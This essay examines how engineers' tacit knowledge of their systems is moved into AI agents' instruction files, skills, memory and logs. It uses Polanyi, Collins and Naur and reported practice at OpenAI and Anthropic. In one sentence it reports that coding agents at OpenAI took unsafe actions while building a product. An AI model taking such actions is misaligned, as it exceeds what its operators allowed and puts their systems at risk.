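# How engineers' knowledge of their systems moves into the instructions, memories and logs of AI agents

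## What engineers know about their systems and where that knowledge was kept

Engineers who run a large computer system know things about it that its code and manuals leave out, such as why a setting has an odd value, which warnings can be ignored, and what happened the last time someone tried the obvious fix. For most of the history of software, they kept this knowledge in their heads and passed it on in conversation. AI agents now do much of the same work at the companies that build AI. These agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. An agent new to a project has none of the engineers' knowledge, so engineers write it down in files for the agent to read, and agents add their own notes and records.

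### A timeout of 230 seconds

In an invented example, a machine-learning lab trains a model on several thousand GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. At every step the GPUs exchange results, and none can continue until all have finished, so a monitoring program stops the job if an exchange takes too long. The code sets this limit at 230 seconds and doesn't explain why. One engineer knows that a hardware fault sometimes freezes the whole job for about three minutes and then clears, and that a shorter limit used to kill jobs that would have recovered. She also knows that when a job does stop, she can ignore the machine named in the error message, because it was usually just waiting for the one that had failed.

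Both halves of the example have real counterparts. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a guide from the developers of a widely used training library, warns that the process that first reports such a timeout rarely caused it. It adds that at Meta, raising the limit (ten minutes by default) almost never helps, because the processes have usually fallen out of step and will wait forever. However, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports freezes of 60 to 200 seconds on another cluster, which end in a failed run if the software handles them badly. The exact limit could matter a great deal there. An engineer who has read only the general advice does not know which situation she is in, and finding out can take a long time. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), one defective part can bring down an entire job, and engineers may spend hours or days looking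 for it.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what someone has put into words, figures or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put into words, or cannot. The distinction comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of how she does it. A medical student can learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose a patient until she has practised at the bedside. Polanyi argued that people rely on many small clues in order to attend to something else, the way a batsman relies on the bat while watching the ball and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead.

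Polanyi then made the stronger claim that every explicit statement depends on tacit understanding, because someone has to grasp what the statement applies to. A note that reads "ignore the machine in the error message" is useful only to a reader who can tell which errors it covers.

Polanyi's best-known formula, that we can know more than we can tell, leaves open how much of this knowledge people could write down if they tried. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the formula might mean we cannot tell everything at once, or that we can never tell some of it. A lab's staff should write more if the first reading is right, but under the second, some knowledge will stay unrecorded however much they write.

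The sociologist Harry Collins has the most usable account of tacit knowledge, because he divides it by the reason it stays unsaid. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

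Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, the relational kind a bit at a time. He says collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", and he insists on that qualification. The story behind the 230 seconds is plainly relational, and one sentence would record it. An experienced engineer's sense that a training run looks healthy enough to continue is probably partly collective, since it depends on what her colleagues count as healthy. Collins warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a newcomer, who has to talk to someone in each case.

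In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser that American laboratories already had working. No scientist managed to build one from written sources alone. Collins later explained that the length of one electrical lead mattered, and that builders who copied an existing laser got the length right without knowing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this knowledge if nobody knew about the lead. The objection seems right, and it applies to software too. Engineers copy a working setting from one project to the next until nobody knows the reason for it, and then nobody can write the reason down.

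### Naur's argument about programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur applied a similar idea to software. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to fit a new demand into the existing structure.

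Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to start from A's. Under a contract, A supplied the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. B then proposed ways to add the new features. In several major cases, the proposals ignored existing facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have added patches that destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives within the existing structure. B finished the compiler it wanted.

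Other programmers in B's organization later took over the compiler without A's guidance. About ten years after that, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

Advice from the authors worked for as long as B had it. Documentation alone failed because B's programmers, though highly motivated, did not see that the relevant pages applied to their problem. A second case suggests the same. The programmers who diagnosed faults in a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories had worked on it full time for years, since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that the long-time programmers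 solved easily.

The two anecdotes cannot prove that documentation must always fall short, but Naur also gives an argument in principle. He reasons that to change a program well, a programmer has to recognise which existing facility a new demand resembles. In his view, nobody can reduce that kind of resemblance to criteria, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so no set of written rules can contain the theory. Rocha (2025) stresses that the claim concerns what people can articulate at all, so making documentation easier to produce, for instance by having an AI write it, does not answer it.

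The weak step in Naur's argument is the one from rules to documents. Documents can also contain worked examples, rejected designs and the history of a mistake, and a reader might learn to recognize resemblances from those even if no list of criteria could teach it. Naur's cases show that group B needed more than the documentation it had, but they don't show what better documents or a different reader would have achieved. He also had no comparison group. In the same paper, he discounts reports of successful programming methods because nobody had tested the methods in controlled experiments, and by that standard his own thesis is a plausible conjecture.

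The computer scientist Donald Knuth, by contrast, believed that good prose conveys a program's theory very well. He proposed literate programming, in which a programmer writes an essay with the code embedded in it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) revives the idea for teams of people and agents, but has no experiment yet to show that it helps.

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, treats code as a form of knowledge that exists even when nobody has it in mind, with the advantage that a machine can check it. One example is a radiotherapy program that contains a measured constant for a particular treatment machine, along with a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the machine has drifted. A similar test could check whether 230 seconds is still longer than the freezes on the invented cluster, but it could not show why the lab chose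 to put up with the freezes instead of replacing the hardware.

Naur also argued that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and the death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called reviving a program from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised organizations to throw the code away and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

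The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks this is wrong about large companies. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke writes that teams take over abandoned code all the time, and describes doing so personally by tracing one path through the system from end to end and branching out from there. Goedecke argues that rewriting a big system from scratch cannot work, because its users depend on thousands of its quirks, and adds that nobody fully understands such a system anyway. The compiler GCC grew from about a hundred thousand lines in 1987 to over fourteen million in 2015.

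CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) replies that a newcomer can learn how a program works, but that this understanding is a new theory, and the thinking that produced the original is gone. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Naur also allowed that a revived theory may differ from the first one. A new theory is often good enough for running and changing a system, but much less useful for explaining why the first team made a particular choice.

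### How organizations remembered before agents

In practice, no organization relied on documents alone. Organizational memory consists of the people, documents, routines and tools in which an organization keeps what it has learned.

Much of what engineers knew about their systems was whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for the way members of a group remember who knows what, so that nobody has to know everything. It works well in small, stable teams. Larger organizations try to keep a directory of experts, but according to *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), people usually get busy and stop updating it, and then everyone quietly abandons it. When an expert resigns, colleagues lose track of whom to ask even faster.

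Engineers also wrote down what they knew in runbooks and incident reports. A runbook gives the steps for a known task or failure. An incident report describes a failure afterwards, including what people wrongly suspected, which is often the most valuable part. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes some customers whose programs began to crash after they installed a new library for communication between GPUs. The crashes stopped when they went back to the old library, so the new one seemed to be at fault. The actual cause was one wrongly set variable in the customers' own scripts, which made the new library load a component of the old one. The corrected script doesn't show that anyone suspected the new library, so unless someone records this, the next engineer who sees the same symptoms is likely to suspect it too.

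In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it enters the system. If the reviewer asks "why 230?", the first engineer answers, sometimes in writing, and then at least two people know the reason.

Tools can hold knowledge too. Sam Foreman trains language models on supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, describes a launch program that kills a job once it has printed nothing for a set time, because the operating system still lists a hung job as running. One evening in May 2026, a training job stopped printing after step 37. Thirty minutes later the launcher killed it, found no error message that pointed to a faulty machine, replaced one anyway and restarted the job, all without an engineer's involvement. The second attempt had reached step 296 when its allotted time ran out. Somebody's judgement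 about when silence means a job has hung had become a number in a script, and a person who finds that number without an explanation will wonder about it, as they would about the 230.

### The files that agents read and write

An **agent** acts on a system as well as commenting on it. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents as models that break a goal into steps, use tools such as compilers and debuggers, and adapt to the results. In the example of the stalled job, an agent could read the errors, change the timeout and restart the job.

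A model's **context window** is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Burke points out that the model learns nothing during an ordinary working session, and that any continuity comes from text that software puts back into the window. Burke adds that, on Naur's view, the programmer is therefore still the only one who can hold the theory.

An **instruction file** is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads when it starts work on a project. The engineer could add a line telling agents to leave the timeout at 230 seconds and explaining why. If the lab later replaces its network hardware and nobody changes the line, the result is **documentation drift**, a growing gap between a system's documentation and its actual behavior.

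A **skill** is a written procedure, much like a runbook, that an agent loads only when a task requires it. It is usually stored in a file called SKILL.md. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes that companies use skills as the basic unit for passing institutional knowledge to agents and, through them, to their own engineers.

**Agent memory** consists of notes that an agent, or software around it, saves from one session for use in later ones. Sundaresan's Hivemind design would let one employee's agent query the memory of another employee's agent. Sundaresan expects such notes to capture only what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and only the traces of it that surface while a person works with an AI. Hivemind is a prototype, and its benefit to a company is still unmeasured.

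A **run log** is the stored record of the commands, outputs, errors and messages from an agent's work or a computing job. On a training cluster, it may include numeric fault codes from the GPU's driver software. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), for example, code 79 means that a GPU has dropped out. Agents' logs can be very detailed. Monperrus analysed 29,260 of them to see what the agents tried, what they observed and which code they kept.

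Engineers keep knowledge in so many places that two of them will eventually conflict. They use the term **system of record** for the one place whose version of a fact counts when that happens. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) expects software organizations to accumulate chats, traces, decisions and incident records, and suggests that their central problem may shift from finding knowledge to managing its authority. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) calls for a shared reference layer for agents, and for people to govern that layer because its contents directly shape what the agents do.

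If Collins is right, much of what engineers know is relational, and a file will keep it better than the memory of someone who may resign. But engineers who can rely on a file for the reasons behind a system have less cause to learn them, and their team can lose its shared understanding of its software, which the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls cognitive debt. Does moving working knowledge into these files preserve it, or does it leave the organization unable to understand, audit or rebuild its systems?

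## How far the shift has gone at OpenAI and Anthropic

A small team at OpenAI has tried keeping almost everything an engineer would need to know about a product in files. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product without writing any of its code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the first version of the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md.

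The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the shared store for a project's files and their change history. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, though no team built the same product by hand for comparison. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product.

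Engineers could review a change before it was merged, but they didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents for reviews and revised the change until all the agent reviewers approved it. Because the second reader was usually another agent, the reason for a setting like the 230-second timeout could enter the repository without a second person seeing it. *Zero Human-Written Code*, a summary of Lopopolo's later work by the software vendor ZenML, describes a team with no human code review.

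### What the agent could not see

Progress was slower at first than the team had expected. Lopopolo attributes this to missing tools and structure, not to a lack of ability in Codex. Whenever the agent failed, the engineers identified what it lacked, often a piece of knowledge, and had Codex add it.

Lopopolo's rule is that anything an agent can't reach while it is running "effectively doesn't exist". That covers documents stored elsewhere, chat threads and whatever the engineers remember. If the team settles on a design pattern in Slack and nobody records it in the repository, Codex has no more information about the decision than an engineer who joins three months later. But the new engineer will pick up a good deal that nobody wrote down by working with people who took part in the discussion, while Codex has only the text.

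The team first tried to put everything into one large AGENTS.md, and this failed. The file took up context window space that the agent needed for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that the agent could not tell which ones mattered. Some rules went out of date and people stopped maintaining them, and a single large file was hard to check automatically.

The team then cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and made it a map. It points to a directory called docs, which the team treats as the system of record. Lopopolo lists the contents in detail, and these are the main parts:

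| Part of the repository | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | A short guide that the agent always receives, with pointers to everything else |
| ARCHITECTURE.md | A map of the product's areas and the layers within them |
| Design documents | An index of designs, a note of whether each is verified, and the team's core principles |
| Execution plans | Current and finished plans for complex work, with logs of progress and decisions, and a list of known shortcuts to fix later |
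| Quality document | A grade for each area and layer, with a record of gaps over time |
| References | Notes on outside tools, in a form meant for agents |

The decision logs are the most interesting part because they can record what the code doesn't show, such as why the team chose one design over another. But Codex also writes this design history, so an engineer who reads a log a year later may find reasons that nobody at OpenAI had in mind.

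Automatic checks test whether the documents are up to date, properly linked and in the right format. A "doc-gardening" agent also runs regularly, looks for passages that no longer match the code's behavior and proposes corrections. This is an improvement, because most teams have never had anyone whose job was to look for outdated documentation. But the agent compares documents with code. It should catch the mismatch if someone changed the timeout from 230 to 300 seconds and forgot to update the note. If the lab bought new network hardware and the freezes stopped, however, the note and the code would both be out of date but still agree, so the agent would have no mismatch to find. Lopopolo gives no figures for how much stale text the agent finds or misses.

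Where documents were not enough, the team turned rules into code. For example, the code in each area of the product is divided into layers that may depend on each other only in a fixed order, and an automatic check rejects any change that breaks this order. The engineers write the error messages as repair instructions, so the agent gets the relevant knowledge when it makes the mistake. They also had Codex write some small components from scratch instead of using public libraries, because an agent can inspect code in its own repository more easily than it can guess how someone else's code will behave.

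The code still got messier, because Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down "golden principles" and set background agents to look for violations. An engineer can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says that human taste is now "captured once" and enforced from then on. That seems too strong, since in the same account the engineers continually turn review comments and bug reports into new rules. They seem to be like Collins's baker, who has to keep judging which loaves are still acceptable.

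Lopopolo acknowledges the main uncertainty: the team does not know how well the design of a fully agent-written system holds together over years. Naur's compiler had about ten years to decay. The engineers who started OpenAI's project were presumably still around throughout its five months, and in Naur's story things go well while the original engineers are around.

The project was also new, so it had no veterans whose knowledge had to go into the files and no old code full of settings that somebody had once chosen for a reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can extend a large program for months by working from written knowledge, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company tries to write down what people have learned from running a system for years.

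### From one team to the whole company

OpenAI has since used a similar method on a commercial product. At the QCon conference in San Francisco on 17 November 2026, Brian Yang, who works on advertising at OpenAI, said the company built the ads product for ChatGPT in six weeks. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Codex agents wrote all of the code. Yang's team used several layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments where mistakes do little harm) and reviewed changes in batches. Yang also said that agents had written careless code and taken unsafe actions, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

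According to the conference's summary of the talk, on QCon SF's *Brian Yang* page, people remain in charge of "intent, architecture, constraints, and release decisions". This division is sensible, but it depends on knowledge that those people may be losing. Deciding whether a release is safe requires knowing what could go wrong, and engineers used to learn much of that by writing the code.

Agents are in use far beyond these two teams. In a discussion published in July (OpenAI, 2026), Drew Johnston, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, said that more than 95% of staff had used Codex in the past month, including lawyers and recruiters. In a given week, about a tenth of the company's users ran more than ten agents at once at some point. Some departments switched from chatbots to agents within two or three weeks. Johnston thinks the models had been capable enough for some time, and that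 the departments needed an enthusiast and a willingness to "formalize some of the kind of tacit knowledge that is floating around". If so, they were probably writing down mostly what Collins calls relational knowledge, since a few weeks would hardly be enough for anything deeper.

As a result, more people now change systems they do not maintain. The technology publication Every reports that product managers, data scientists and sales staff use Codex to submit code that runs on OpenAI's internal systems. The infrastructure engineers who maintain those systems have to deal with code that the person who submitted it may be unable to explain.

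### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI about its staff, but much less about its documents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company from the inside. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study drew on personnel records, data on agent use, calendars, Slack threads, the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and conversations with 17 employees.

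The change was fast. In an earlier Anthropic study, using data from August 2025, most staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, the company's model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, agents in interactive sessions, which a person directs, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That count excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

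An hour of agent time is hard to compare with an hour of a person's time, so the ratio does not mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work. But output per person has also risen. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters went on to add much more code, and the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. As the researchers point out, engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the adopters may have differed from the others to begin with. The deletion figures are some evidence that agents' code doesn't have more obvious mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that engineers understand it, because engineers also leave code alone when they don't know what would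 break without it.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. In an interactive session, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. They also calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of what her agents had written that week.

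Nobody needs to read all of it, but someone has to choose what to read, and employees increasingly give that job to agents too. The study calls managing agents "meta-work". This includes building tools that show what the agents are doing, writing specifications for groups of agents, and having one agent review another's output. One employee built an agent to sort other agents' requests for attention. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group, which has the most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports the 22% as a share of employees' time rather than of sessions, which is a stronger claim, and notes that the estimate comes from summaries of chats.

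Anthropic seems to have arrived at something close to Lopopolo's rule through social pressure. Wilmers and colleagues write that private work, in unrecorded meetings and direct messages, is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Yet the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to the company's growth and to more hiring in non-technical roles, but meeting time is up 16% even for technical staff who manage nobody. Hochstein reports the researchers' guess that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes conversation. If that is right, people at Anthropic still work out the reasons for big decisions by talking, and the agents will learn those reasons only if somebody writes them down.

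### Fewer juniors and many newcomers

Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of the technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. However, *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that the company tripled in size and hires more technical people than before. If the technical staff grew by more than half, Anthropic has more junior technical employees than it used to, even at the lower share.

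The link to AI rests partly on what managers report. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes an internal survey from April 2026. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. When hiring, managers also now give more weight to judgment and the ability to work independently, and less to expertise in a particular technical field.

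This last change is more simply explained by what models learn in training than by expertise moving into files. A model learns a great deal about making programs run faster, for example, from its training data, and no engineer at Anthropic had to write that down. The model cannot get local knowledge from public text, such as why a particular cluster has a 230-second timeout. The hiring figures do not show where that kind of knowledge is now.

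Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures and complex systems, interprets the study using cognitive systems engineering. This branch of safety research developed in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the control of dangerous equipment. According to Hochstein, its central finding is that automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than just less work, and meta-work fits this finding well.

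Hochstein also thinks the agents are poor teammates. An engineer in the study compares them to small children who report an unopened juice box with the same urgency as a cut finger. The agents cannot judge when to interrupt because they have no good picture of what the engineer is doing. This affects engineers' knowledge as well as their comfort, because an engineer who answers trivial and serious questions in the same rush has little time to find out why the serious one came up.

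Hochstein worries more about where senior engineers will come from. Companies want people with judgment, but engineers usually acquire it by starting as juniors, and Hochstein calls the trend "unsurprising and depressing". One company can avoid the problem for years by hiring people who learned elsewhere, but if every company did so, the industry would eventually run out of them.

Rapid growth and internal moves may also bring the effect on organizational memory sooner at Anthropic. According to 华尔街见闻, the company tripled in size within a year, so at least two-thirds of its employees must have been there for less than a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that longer-serving employees were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. Both changes make it harder to know whom to ask, and would give the company a strong reason to put its knowledge in files even if it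 had no agents.

Both companies are describing themselves, and both sell the agents in question. Bot Mutiny recounts that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing its study shortly before an expected stock market listing. But much of the study does not flatter the company, which would have little reason to invent a fall in junior hiring. A more serious problem is that neither company has measured what its staff understand. Nobody asked an engineer to explain part of a system or predict the effect of changing it. The amount of unread text, the time spent on meta-work and the rate at which engineers delete code are all indirect signs, and a team could do well or badly on any of them while understanding its software perfectly.

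### Anthropic's customers

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's researchers also held 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that the researchers chose American companies for their variety, from hedge funds to trucking firms, and do not present them as representative. Few of these companies had laid people off because of AI, but most were hiring less. In this they resemble Anthropic, which is some evidence that the hiring pattern is not limited to AI companies.

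The interviews also revealed a reason why knowledge may not reach the files. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account, describes an executive whose employees would not say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to keep that time for themselves. Employees who fear extra work have good reason to hide the automated procedures they have built. Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, and here the use of agents has created new secrets.

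Other employees had used AI to build programs they could not have written themselves. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made one to monitor filtration and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. It is unclear who will maintain such programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard in the same way but dropped the idea after working out the costs.

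Law firms also offered the only direct answer to Hochstein's worry. AI can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, so firms have juniors review the AI's drafts with senior lawyers, hoping the juniors will develop judgment that way. A software team could do the same with its agents' changes, but Lopopolo's team would have to bring back some of the human review it gave up to save time.

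## Instruction files and skills: what people write down and how it ages

An engineer's instructions have no effect until software loads them into the agent's context window, and each coding agent has its own rules for what gets loaded.

### How a file reaches the agent

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describe how the two companies' agents load instruction files, as of mid-2026. Both agents first load a personal file containing an engineer's preferences for all projects. They then load the project's own files, from the top directory down to the one where she started the agent. Claude Code can also load an organization-wide file before these, and users cannot disable it.

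| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| File name | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |
| Files used in one directory | The shared file and a private CLAUDE.local.md | Only one; an AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it |
| Directories below the starting point | Loads their files once the agent reads something there | Ignores them |
| Size | Loads files in full; Anthropic recommends under 200 lines each | Stops at 32 KiB for all files together, unless someone raises the limit |

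Both programs join their instruction files end to end, with the most specific last, and leave the model to resolve any contradictions. OpenAI expects the more specific file to prevail because it comes later in the text. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily.

Codex limits the combined size of instruction files to roughly 5,000 words, which is plenty for one file but not for a company with many nested ones. It adds files from the top down and stops when it reaches the limit, so it leaves out the files closest to the work, which are the most likely to contain local knowledge.

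Suppose the engineer at the invented lab saves this file in the directory for one of its clusters:

```
# clusters/west/AGENTS.md

- Leave the communication timeout at 230 seconds.
- Reason: a network fault can freeze a job for about three
  minutes and then clear. A shorter limit kills jobs that
  would have recovered.
```

The first line is a rule and the second is the reason for it. If she starts Codex in that directory, it loads both. But if a colleague starts Codex in the top directory and asks it to tidy up the settings of every cluster, it does not load the file. Claude Code would load a CLAUDE.md from the cluster's directory as soon as it opened another file there, but it does not read AGENTS.md, so the engineer would also need a one-line CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md.

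An agent can obey the rule without knowing the reason, but the reason helps when the rule might be wrong. Anyone who knows that the lab has bought new network hardware can tell from the second line that the first may be obsolete, and can check recent logs for three-minute freezes. An engineer who wanted to save space might put the reason in an HTML comment, which does not show in the formatted page. Claude Code strips these comments before loading the file, so the file's maintainers would know why the limit is 230 seconds, but the agent usually would not.

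Neither line forces the agent to do anything. Anthropic describes the files as context that Claude tries to follow, and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point, regardless of what the model decides. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) adds that the format has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed a rule, so a team may never notice that the agent missed one.

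A skill takes up little room in an agent's context until the agent needs it. Under the Agent Skills specification, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a task matches the description, the agent loads the full SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, and opens any further files if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill that lets Claude fill in PDF forms, which it could previously only read. A lab could store its procedure for diagnosing a stalled training job as a skill too.

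The weak point of skills is that the agent must match its task to a description. For example, an agent that finds a stopped job has to recognize that a skill about communication timeouts applies. Naur's group B had the right pages but did not see that they applied. A one-sentence description solves this problem only if its writer correctly guessed how the problem would look. References to other documents in an instruction file have the same weakness. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent may ignore a referenced document, or load a long one it does not need, unless the file explains what the document contains and when to read it.

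### What the files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files for the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public repositories. The median length is between 336 and 535 words, depending on the tool, but the files vary a great deal. One has 21 lines on running commands, code style and directories, and another has 329 lines in 74 sections.

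The researchers read 332 of the files and sorted their contents into 16 categories. Test procedures were the most common, in 75.9% of files, followed by details of how to write the code (70.8%), architecture (68.1%), the team's development process (65.1%) and commands for building and running the program (63.0%). Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found a similar emphasis in 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. They also covered a fourth format, the rules files of the code editor Cursor, and averaged the results across formats. Lists of things to do and avoid were the most common, at 81.2%, followed by build and run commands at 71.0%. Test commands appeared in 59.1% of files and security rules in 29.9%. Only 18.8% included anything on who owns a part of the system or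 whom to contact, so most files leave out the knowledge of whom to ask, which Wegner called transactive memory.

Neither set of categories includes the reasons for decisions. Some of the architecture sections probably give reasons, but neither team counted them. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on whether engineers' knowledge is reaching the files, because an agent that can often work out the test command from the code cannot work out why somebody chose 230 seconds.

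Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also describe the files as hard to read. They used the Flesch reading ease score, in which a higher number means an easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The median was 42 for Claude Code's files, 44 for Copilot's and 51 for Codex's, while an average newspaper scores between 60 and 70. However, the formula suits these files badly. One person rated 100 of them by eye, and the ratings barely agreed with the scores (a correlation of 0.19). The files that scored as easy were mostly lists of short commands, and many that scored as hard gave the fullest account of how the system fits together. Deleting the reason for the timeout would probably raise the score of the engineer's file.

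All of these figures come from open-source projects, and mostly from projects that coding agents had already contributed to. Both teams drew their samples from AIDev, a collection of such repositories. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) notes that most studies of instruction files have relied on repositories of this kind. Shanto and colleagues found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the repositories in the more popular half of their sample and 50.2% in the less popular half. The rates for public software as a whole are presumably lower.

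It is hard to say how an AI company's private files would compare. Open-source maintainers have to explain their projects to strangers, whereas a company's engineers can ask a colleague. But a company that runs its own clusters has far more to write down about hardware and past failures than most public projects.

### How the files age

Developers mostly add to these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical change to a Claude Code file adds 57 words, while for all three tools the typical change deletes fewer than 15. Of 100 edits they examined that were made after a file's creation, two-thirds added instructions, about a third reworded existing ones and at most 19 removed any. Shanto and colleagues counted headings and saw the same pattern in all 16 of their categories. For building and running the program, developers added 959 headings and deleted 239.

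This imbalance makes sense, because an engineer who sees an agent make a mistake knows what to add, but usually nothing draws her attention to a line that has stopped being true. To delete the note about 230 seconds, someone would have to notice that the freezes had stopped, remember that the note existed, and be confident that the two were connected.

The same process affects what gets into the files. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a reviewer catches something Claude should have known. Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of changes to Copilot's files came within two weeks of an agent's change that had failed or needed heavy review. For CLAUDE.md, by contrast, 65.2% of changes accompanied a change to the code. Learning from mistakes works well for common problems but badly for a fault that appears twice a year, because the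 team may lose several training runs before anyone writes the line.

Researchers disagree about how many files are neglected, though their figures are nearly the same. In the 448 files whose history Shanto and colleagues could examine, 40.4% had only one recorded modification. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues call the files actively maintained because between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The 40.4% figure may be too high, since Shanto and colleagues took their histories from changes that agents had submitted and would have missed edits that people made directly.

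*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a higher share, 58.45% of 6,145 files, had exactly one commit, but two-thirds of those files were less than six months old. An unchanged file may be new or still correct.

The one figure for companies comes from a study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, cited in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). In the 441 company repositories studied, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. If companies neglect their files more than open-source projects do, the surveys of public repositories overstate how well such files are maintained overall. But the age of the files could explain some of the difference here too.

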